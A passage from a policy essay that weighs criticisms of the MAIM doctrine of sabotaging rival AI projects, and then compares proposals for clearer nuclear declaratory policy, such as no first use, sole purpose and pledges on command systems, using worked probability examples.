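Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM has a useful red line, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence does not always need a precise one. They accept that a threshold such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would mean too little to guide anyone. But they think states could start with a vague line and clarify it through regular talks. If the talks failed, states could use early, mild sabotage to signal to the developer that it had gone too far.

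Defenders of deliberate vagueness give two examples of vague rules that work. American generals, they write, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Laws also use words such as "reasonable" without defining them, and people still obey those laws.

Neither the cyberattack example nor the legal one is convincing for AI. In 2018 American officials left open the possibility of a nuclear response to cyberattacks but did not promise one. Rivals may also have spared the power grid because they were not at war with the United States, or because they feared conventional retaliation. The word "reasonable" works in law because courts apply it to thousands of cases and publish their decisions, so people learn what it means. States considering sabotage would have no court and very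 few cases to learn from.

Mild sabotage is also hard to use as a warning. The mildest steps on the escalation ladder are covert, and hackers who spoil a training run want it to look like an ordinary failure. If they succeed, the developer will look for a software bug and start again. The saboteur can make the warning clear by admitting what it did, but then it loses the protection against retaliation that secrecy gave it.

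Regular talks are a stronger answer. They could correct a misunderstanding before anyone acted, without requiring the two governments to agree on an exact number. But talks work by making the line less vague, so this part of the reply supports reducing vagueness over time.

### Whether a rival could see the line being crossed

Arnold is mainly concerned that the United States and China cannot observe each other's progress well enough to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. They might attack a harmless project, or miss a dangerous one until it was too late. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, which are much harder to see than buildings.

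A government could easily attack the wrong project. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival has begun fully automated AI research. Analysts would see suspicious signs, such as a new data center and unusual secrecy, 90% of the time if the rival had begun and 20% if it had not. After seeing the signs, they should put the chance at about 8%. A government that always attacked on this evidence would hit a harmless project about eleven times out of twelve. It might still attack if it thought its survival was at stake.

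In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a similar concern that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen but argue that any race for superintelligence has the same problem, with or without MAIM. They say frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder and better information would make a mistake less likely.

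This is a good reply to someone who thinks that rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but it works only if governments would be about as ready to attack without MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most governments now treat AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. If a published doctrine of sabotage weakened that norm, it could cause additional attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the norm to change in any case as officials come to understand the stakes.

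Abecassis adds that the plan for improving observation is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, but a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can begin with spying, because security at most AI companies is poor, and add inspections later. That could work for now, but if American threats succeeded in protecting AI companies from theft, China would also find it harder to see what the companies were doing, which would make MAIM less reliable.

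The critics and defenders also disagree about how much time a rival would have to respond. Abecassis says an intelligence recursion might be too fast to identify and answer, and Arnold cites Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, and that states could set earlier lines if those projections proved wrong. Earlier lines would bring back the problem of distinguishing dangerous work from ordinary work. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so evidence cannot yet settle how fast one would be.

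### Whether the threat would be believed

Even a state that knew where the line was might doubt that sabotage would stop its AI project. Abecassis notes that developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China continually sabotage each other, and both continue to develop AI, but more slowly.

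Rehman and colleagues argue that a state may continue an AI project even if it believes the threat of sabotage. Stopping voluntarily would leave it about as badly off as being sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state and finishing the project costs 10. If sabotage works 80% of the time, continuing still brings an expected gain of 20 for a cost of 10. Sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time for the state to prefer stopping. Threatening wider hostilities could change the result, but that would make MAIM a threat of war.

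Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if it did not stop the project. The developer would have to spend money on protection, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. They also doubt that a state would continue at any cost if it expected such a response. These benefits are plausible, but they amount to slowing a rival, which is less than the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) suggests.

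Wildeford and Delaney's strongest objection is that the nuclear doctrines of the states involved might deter sabotage. For example, China might hesitate to attack an American data center with malicious software because the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack. Its leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or attribution, since sabotage disrupts a project whether or not anyone identifies the saboteur. But that does not explain why the saboteur would accept the risk of being identified.

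Their own example makes the objection harder to answer. If vague American warnings have kept rivals from attacking the power grid, similar warnings could keep China from attacking data centers, and the threat of sabotage would deter much less.

### Signaling restraint

A state that leads in AI could also try to reassure its rivals so that they have less reason to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, examines how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if it gained an overwhelming advantage. Such a promise resembles a negative security assurance, but the United States would give it before it had that advantage.

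Such a promise faces two difficulties. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that restrains a government today may have little effect once AI has made that government far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that the government's intentions may change, because new leaders take office or because power changes what leaders want.

A government would not show restraint by making a large sacrifice in advance, though doing so can show resolve in an ordinary crisis. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 20 to a government that intends to leave its rivals alone, and 50 to one that plans to dominate them, because the second also gets to carry out its plan. The aggressive government would make any sacrifice that the restrained one would, so rivals would learn nothing from it.

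Rivals would have more reason to believe a government's promise not to attack if the government would lose something valuable by breaking it. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The arrangement would fail if the chips were worth too little compared with global dominance, or if the United States could retake them by force. The host could make retaking them harder by destroying the chips as soon as it saw an attack begin.

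The United States could also try to build AI systems that refuse to help it attack other countries. Developers do not yet know how to make such refusals reliable. Rivals would also need proof that the United States had no secret system without this restriction, which might mean tracking most of the country's large computing facilities.

More modest steps could still help if rivals were already uncertain. For example, suppose Chinese officials see a 50% chance that AI can give anyone an overwhelming advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 40% chance that Washington would then use it against China. The combined risk is 10%. If they would consider a preventive attack only above 8%, persuading them to lower the last figure to 30% would be enough, because the combined risk would fall to 7.5%. Patell and Guest suggest several steps that might have this effect, including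 stronger congressional oversight of secret weapons programs that use AI, but they warn that some could backfire by suggesting that powerful new weapons were close.

RAND researchers have proposed related alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient so that attacking it would achieve less. This conflicts directly with MAIM, which requires AI projects to remain vulnerable.

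### Why vagueness is riskier for gradual research

A state that does not know which attacks would bring retaliation can avoid the danger by not attacking, and in peacetime it usually loses little by holding back. A state developing AI has no equally easy choice, because its companies are already doing research that might eventually cross the line, and stopping well short of it could mean falling behind a rival that does not stop. The earlier model of an unstated line does not fit this case because it assumed that an attacker could always choose zero severity and lose nothing.

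The developer also has to guess how advanced the rival believes its project is. Imagine progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the rival would sabotage any project that it believed had reached 0.6. If the rival's estimates can be wrong by 0.15 in either direction, a developer that knows the threshold has to stay below 0.45 to be safe. If the developer knows only that the threshold is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, it has to stay below 0.35. To be safe under a vague threat, the developer has to give up much more research than the rival objects to, and if it finds this intolerable, it may ignore the threat.

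Vagueness can also reward speed. Suppose a project that might have crossed the line faces a 3% chance of sabotage each month. The total chance is about 52% if the project takes two years, but only about 17% if it takes six months. The developer therefore has a reason to hurry, perhaps by skipping safety tests, and to hide its work. Its rival then has less time and less information, which gives it a reason to attack earlier. A vague threat against an invasion does not create the same pressure, because a state that is not planning to invade gains nothing by hurrying.

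The timing of the response also makes mistakes more likely. The victim of an attack knows it happened and can often wait for evidence about who did it. A government that wants to stop a bid for dominance has to act before the harm occurs, when the project may still be an ordinary commercial one. The people running it may be company executives who have never heard the rival government's private warnings and do not think of their work as a military act.

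Research can be a workable trigger if its progress can be measured. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, but inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched uranium. No comparable measurement shows how close an AI project is to automating its own research. Two governments could therefore agree on "intelligence recursion" as the trigger and still disagree, in good faith, about whether it had begun.

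## Proposals for clearer wording

No government can yet define the point at which AI research becomes a bid for dominance, but any nuclear power could say more exactly when it would use its nuclear weapons. Critics of deliberate vagueness have proposed several ways to do this, most of which would specify what triggers a response without committing the government to a particular one.

### No first use

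*No-First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a study by Chambers, Milne and colleagues that Congress required, defines no first use as a pledge "not to employ nuclear weapons except in response to an adversary's nuclear attack". The pledge removes nearly all vagueness about what would trigger nuclear use. But Panda and Narang point out in *Sole Purpose Is Not No First Use* (2021) that it leaves open whether a state may fire once enemy missiles are on their way, or as soon as it judges that a launch is imminent.

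A state that makes this pledge gives up the nuclear threat against invasion, engineered disease and cyberattack. Acton (2017), in *Reforming U.S. Declaratory Policy for Nuclear Use*, worries most about invasion. Conventional forces deter an invader only if they are strong in the right place. In 2017 NATO was stronger than Russia in Europe as a whole but weaker around the Baltic. Russia might have seized territory there and counted on the alliance not to fight a long war to recover it.

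Adversaries seldom believe a no-first-use pledge. In *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2024), Talmadge, Michelini and Narang studied reactions to pledges by the Soviet Union, China and India, and concluded that an adversary finds one credible only if relations are already fairly good or the other state's forces cannot strike it first. China went further than most by keeping warheads apart from most of its missiles for decades, and Washington still had doubts. The United States keeps many of its missiles ready for prompt launch, so a pledge alone would reassure Moscow or Beijing even less.

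Einhorn (2021), in *No first use of nuclear weapons is still a bridge too far*, lists two common objections to a no-first-use pledge. One is that adversaries would ignore the pledge and keep preparing for an American first strike. The other is that the pledge would encourage non-nuclear attacks, because adversaries would no longer fear a nuclear response. These objections are in tension, because an adversary that ignored the pledge would still fear a nuclear response. Both can be right only if adversaries partly believe the pledge, or if some believe it and others do not.

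Supporters of the pledge have a similar difficulty. Tertrais warned in 2009 that enemies could use biological weapons against American or allied populations without risking nuclear retaliation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation responds by citing Sagan's remark that a declaration signals intent and leaves "some residual uncertainty". That uncertainty would preserve some deterrence but also limit how far the pledge could calm an adversary in a crisis.

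### Sole purpose

A sole-purpose declaration describes what nuclear weapons are for, not when a state would use them. Panda and Narang compare it to a woman saying that she owns a car only to drive to work. She could still drive it to the emergency room, whereas a no-first-use pledge would be like promising never to do so.

They compare three versions of the sentence, which differ in how they complete "the sole purpose of the U.S. nuclear arsenal is":

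- to deter a nuclear attack on the United States and its allies "and, if necessary, to retaliate against" one;
- to "deter nuclear attacks" on them, with no mention of retaliation;
- to deter "significant strategic attacks, including nuclear attacks".

Suppose North Korea is moving nuclear warheads to its missile units, and American intelligence concludes that it is preparing to fire. Under the first version, the president would have to wait at least until a missile launched. The second would let him threaten or even order a nuclear strike on the launchers, since he could argue that this served to deter a nuclear attack. The third is close to existing US policy and would also allow a nuclear response to a major biological or conventional attack.

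The first version would therefore weaken deterrence of non-nuclear attacks about as much as a no-first-use policy would. Panda and Narang prefer the second, because it reduces the declared role of nuclear weapons without formally limiting their use. They do not expect any version to persuade Russia, China or North Korea that the United States would never strike first.

Einhorn thinks this compromise would fail in public. Officials would have to admit that the United States could still use nuclear weapons first, and supporters of no first use would call the declaration a trick. Opponents would take "sole purpose" at its ordinary meaning and accuse the administration of a dangerous change in policy. Journalists and officials repeatedly dropped the qualifications when they explained calculated ambiguity, which supports his view.

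Joe Biden endorsed the first version as vice president in January 2017. As president, he approved a posture review that rejected both sole purpose and no first use as posing "an unacceptable level of risk". *The United States has published its Nuclear Declaratory Policy* (2022) reproduces the passage.

### Threats to survival

Under Acton's narrower proposal, the United States would promise to use nuclear weapons only to defend itself, its allies or its partners "from threats to their very existence". It would treat any nuclear attack on them as such a threat, because even a small one could escalate.

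This would replace the defense of "vital interests", which Acton considers far too broad. Within a decade, US presidents and secretaries of state applied that phrase to the safety of space systems, the peaceful handling of maritime disputes and support for young democracies in Latin America. No president would consider nuclear war over these, and adversaries know it. Acton fears that such empty threats could make serious ones harder to believe.

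The existential standard makes the trigger less vague, although the defender would still judge whether a country's existence was in danger. The standard excludes a temporary blackout, and Acton thinks that even an attack on important military satellites would fall far short of it. It would therefore add little deterrence against such attacks, or against the seizure of a few small islands, but it would still cover the conquest of an ally. An adversary would have more reason to believe this threat than the current one, because a president might plausibly take a nuclear risk to prevent a country's destruction.

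A government can also loosen the standard later. Acton noted in 2017 that Russia already had such a policy. Putin relaxed it in 2024.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Do Unto Others* (2013) also recommends limiting nuclear use to existential threats. It offers a useful test for any doctrine, which is whether the United States would consider it morally and legally defensible if other nuclear powers copied it. As an example of such copying, Acton cites Sagan's view that India was imitating the United States in 2003 when it reserved the right to respond to chemical and biological attacks with nuclear weapons.

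Einhorn would keep the phrase "extreme circumstances" but illustrate it with a short list that sets a high threshold of harm for each target. An attack on civilians would have to approach the effects of a nuclear attack. An attack on infrastructure would have to cause widespread deaths and cripple society. Interference with warning or command systems would have to both endanger the US ability to retaliate and signal an imminent nuclear strike. These thresholds correct the main weakness of the 2018 list, which named targets but no level of damage. Einhorn's list would not be exhaustive, so a president could still respond to an unforeseen attack.

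### Ruling out technologies and targets

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) sets out six proposals from unofficial talks between American and Russian experts. One is to "eliminate policies that threaten a nuclear weapons response to cyberattack". A government could do this by deleting the threat from its doctrine, which would leave its position unstated, or by promising not to respond to cyberattacks with nuclear weapons.

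An adversary would easily believe a promise not to answer ordinary cyberattacks with nuclear weapons, since no state has ever done so. It would be less likely to believe the promise if an attack killed 50,000 people. The promise would weaken deterrence most in that case, and a government would probably want an exception for such attacks. Like a list of forbidden weapons, the promise could go out of date.

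Under another proposal, each of the two countries would "refrain from interfering with" the other's "nuclear weapons and related systems", including those for command, communications and warning. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that no agreement currently prohibits targeting them. The pledge would not change when either country might use nuclear weapons, but it would make clear that certain acts are off limits. Without it, a spy entering a ground station's network might never consider that.

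The pledge would limit each side's military options, because many of these systems also serve conventional forces. It might also tempt a government to protect an ordinary military satellite by giving it a minor nuclear role. The Nuclear Threat Initiative concedes that reliable verification may be "very difficult, or even impossible". Spying is a particular problem, because the victim may mistake it for sabotage. To prevent that mistake, the pledge would have to ban spying, which would require intelligence agencies to give up a source of warning.

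*NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability*, a paper from the Singapore research school RSIS, suggests starting with a declaration by the United States, Russia and China that they will not target one another's nuclear command satellites. The three countries would have to agree beforehand on which satellites qualify, but governments keep many of these satellites' roles secret. China might also refuse, because the United States has the most such satellites and would gain the most protection.

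Governments have shown little interest. Jiang (2026) writes that US and Chinese experts called for attention to cyber risks to nuclear systems, but that official policy did not reflect their points. On a related question, the UN General Assembly voted in December 2025 on a resolution about the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. According to RSIS (2026), 118 states supported the resolution, and every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained.

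One Nuclear Threat Initiative proposal would require any cyber operation that could disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent to be approved at the same level as nuclear use, which in the United States means the president. The rule does not depend on trust, since a government could adopt it alone and in secret. It would make an intelligence agency less likely to create a nuclear crisis without the knowledge of the government's leaders.

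### Public vagueness and private warnings

A government could also keep its public wording vague and tell a particular adversary privately what it would not tolerate. US Secretary of State James Baker did something like this when he met Iraq's foreign minister in Geneva in 1991. The adversary learns more about what would provoke a response, what the response would be, or both, while other states learn nothing that would help them plan an attack just short of provoking one. A leader who later decides not to act also risks less embarrassment at home.

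A private warning deters only the government that receives it. It does not reassure allies who are unaware of it, or deter an attacker that nobody thought to warn. The adversary may also doubt a threat that the government making it could later deny. The survey evidence that private threats work almost as well as public ones comes from ordinary Americans, not foreign leaders.

Indirect messages are riskier. During the Soviet-Chinese crisis of 1969, Victor Louis, a Soviet writer with links to the KGB, wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet nuclear forces were aimed at China's nuclear facilities, but that there were "no noticeable preparations for war" in Moscow (Perkovich 2026). A Chinese official could have read this as a threat, a reassurance or one man's opinion. A warning meant to clarify a trigger has to come from someone who plainly speaks for the government.

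### The case against nuclear "mission creep"

*Resisting the risks of nuclear mission creep* (Berghofer 2023), a European Leadership Network policy brief, opposes using nuclear weapons to deter threats from new technologies. It mainly criticizes Britain's clause on emerging technologies with a "comparable impact".

Berghofer argues that very little is comparable to a nuclear weapon. Some so-called tactical weapons have an explosive power above 100 kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb, and their radiation spreads across borders and lasts for years. Britain has not defined what would count as a comparable impact. In its public register of national risks, anything above 1,000 deaths is "catastrophic", far fewer than a nuclear attack on a city would cause. Berghofer found only four new-technology risks in the register that could have a significant or catastrophic impact. Of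 these, only a failure of the national electricity grid could reach the catastrophic level, and the government put the chance of such a failure at 5% or less.

She also doubts that the threat would work, because attackers may be hard to identify, or may be small groups spread across the world, some backed by governments. The threat could even increase other states' interest in the technologies it is meant to deter, and give Russia and China an excuse to build more low-yield nuclear weapons.

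Berghofer mainly recommends that Britain become more resilient by building backup systems, preparing for pandemics, strengthening its cyber defenses and teaching people to recognize disinformation. These measures would also help against accidents and natural disasters, which makes their cost easier to justify. She would also have Britain keep conventional retaliation for some cases, pursue arms control where possible, and hold a public debate before widening the role of its nuclear weapons.

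The argument about attribution proves less than Berghofer suggests, because a government that cannot identify an attacker cannot retaliate with conventional weapons either. It supports resilience over every kind of punishment. She also accepts that future technologies might match the effects of nuclear weapons, the possibility the British clause was written to cover.

Britain's military weakness is a more practical obstacle. Palmer (2026), in *Deterrence*, argues that years of cuts have left the country with few ways to punish a serious attack other than a strategic nuclear strike, which in nearly all cases would be disproportionate and probably suicidal. At most three of its attack submarines, which carry its long-range cruise missiles, are available at any time, and they must also protect the nuclear-armed submarines. A government in that position could adopt narrower wording, but it would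 need to spend heavily on conventional weapons or resilience to replace whatever deterrence it gave up.

### What non-nuclear states lose

Non-nuclear states promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and negative security assurances are part of what they received in return. The treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, so the exchange becomes uneven if a nuclear power can withdraw its assurance whenever technology changes.

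If there is a 3% chance each year that some invention leads a nuclear power to withdraw its assurance, the assurance has only about a 47% chance of lasting 25 years. A government deciding whether its country can safely do without nuclear weapons has to think at least that far ahead.

The older exception for states that break their non-proliferation obligations is less of a problem than one based on emerging technology, since a state can keep its protection by obeying the treaty but cannot control what other countries invent. Many non-nuclear states also have advanced biotechnology and AI industries, and could lose their protection because of what those industries might make possible. In practice, the danger to a friendly country is remote, and no state is known to have reconsidered its renunciation of nuclear weapons because of such a clause.

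The clauses do weaken the nuclear powers' position in negotiations. In 2010 they agreed with the treaty's other members to "further diminish the role and significance of nuclear weapons" in their doctrines. Berghofer considers nuclear deterrence of new technologies a violation of that political commitment. The criticism is fair when a doctrine adds triggers, but less fair to Britain's clause, which so far only reserves a right to review a promise.

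The treaty's members discussed these questions again in New York in April and May 2026. The first draft of the final document included language on no first use, legally binding assurances and interference with nuclear command systems. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that later drafts removed or weakened all of it. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five recognized nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments. The conference then failed to reach consensus for the third time in a row, mainly because of a sentence about Iran, so even the weaker text was not adopted.

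Clearer wording, such as a no-first-use pledge, might not win lasting support. Einhorn reports the view that disarmament advocates would praise the pledge briefly, then ask for deeper cuts and a ban on testing. Non-nuclear states also disagree among themselves, since some depend on American nuclear protection.

### Why defenders want to keep the option

*Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration*, a 2026 Atlantic Council paper by Kroenig and Rosenstein, recommends rejecting both no first use and sole purpose. They expect the United States soon to face two adversaries, Russia and China, with nuclear arsenals as large as its own, and possibly two wars at once. If its conventional forces were busy in one region, the possibility of nuclear use would help deter an attack in the other. They want to "retain some ambiguity", as the 2018 review put it, so that an adversary must assume that even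 a non-nuclear attack could bring a nuclear response.

In *A five-pillar plan to deter strategic attacks*, Massa and Marine (2025) apply the argument to new technology. They would keep the option of a nuclear response, in extreme cases, to the release of a deadly pathogen, a cyberattack that disrupts much of the economy, or large conventional strikes on nuclear forces and their command systems.

Allies' fears are the best-documented part of this case. Japan relies on possible American first use to deter a large conventional attack by China, and several NATO members in Eastern Europe rely on it to deter Russia. According to Panda and Narang, such concerns stopped the Obama administration from adopting sole purpose in 2016. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) also emphasizes the "apparent fervor" of allied objections. An American pledge could alarm allies who believe it without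 reassuring adversaries who distrust it.

Defenders add that frightened allies might build their own nuclear weapons. This is possible but untested, and allied governments have an interest in making their fears sound serious.

Most of these arguments support keeping the option of first use, not being vague about it. Japan is concerned about whether the United States would use nuclear weapons to save it from conquest, and the existential standard or Einhorn's list would convey that willingness more plainly than "extreme circumstances" does. In defense of vagueness itself, Kroenig and Rosenstein, like Massa and Marine, mostly repeat the claim that doubt complicates an adversary's calculations.

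### A disease that no state admits releasing

In a hypothetical case, a nuclear-armed state uses AI to design a contagious virus and secretly releases it in an American city. Within six weeks, the virus kills 40,000 people in the United States. Scientists find that someone engineered the virus, and US intelligence agencies are 70% sure which government did it. That government denies responsibility and blames terrorists.

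| Wording adopted before the attack | What it would commit the United States to do |
|---|---|
| No first use | Not use nuclear weapons, however many people die |
| Sole purpose, including retaliation | In effect, the same |
| Sole purpose, deterrence only | Nothing explicit, though nuclear use would contradict the stated purpose |
| Existential threats only | Not use nuclear weapons unless the disease endangers a country's survival |
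| Einhorn's list | Nothing, but it signals that nuclear use is unlikely unless deaths approach those of a nuclear attack |
| No nuclear response to cyberattack | Nothing, because a virus is not a cyberattack |
| Pledge on command systems | Nothing |
| Public vagueness with a private warning | Whatever the warning promised, if this government received one |

None of the public wordings requires the United States to punish anyone. They differ only in what they rule out, and the death toll matters for just two of them. Forty thousand deaths would be about one American in 8,500, which would not threaten the country's existence. The same number in Estonia would be about one person in 35, and its government might reasonably think the state was in danger.

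If the virus came instead from a non-nuclear state complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2022 US assurance would already rule out a nuclear response, because releasing a disease violates the ban on biological weapons but not the promise to stay non-nuclear. Britain could review its own assurance before responding.

The use of AI matters mainly for attribution. If only two governments could design such a virus, evidence of engineering would narrow the search considerably. Massa and Marine warn that gene editing, synthetic biology and AI could give non-state groups frightening biological weapons, which would make the attacker's denial more plausible. If a president who was 70% sure of the attacker's identity retaliated with nuclear weapons, there would be a 30% chance of striking an innocent country. Vague wording would keep nuclear retaliation available as an option but would not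 make it easier to justify.

An attacker that plans to deny responsibility is counting on not being identified. Suppose it expects to gain 5 units from the attack and sees a 20% chance of being identified and punished. The punishment would have to do it more than 25 units of harm to deter it. If better disease surveillance and intelligence raised the chance of punishment to 60%, a little over 8 units would be enough, and conventional weapons or sanctions might achieve that. If faster vaccines cut the attacker's gain to 2, the necessary punishment would fall to 10 even without better attribution. Massa and Marine want investment in attribution and resilience, and Berghofer wants investment in resilience, although they disagree about what the nuclear doctrine should say.
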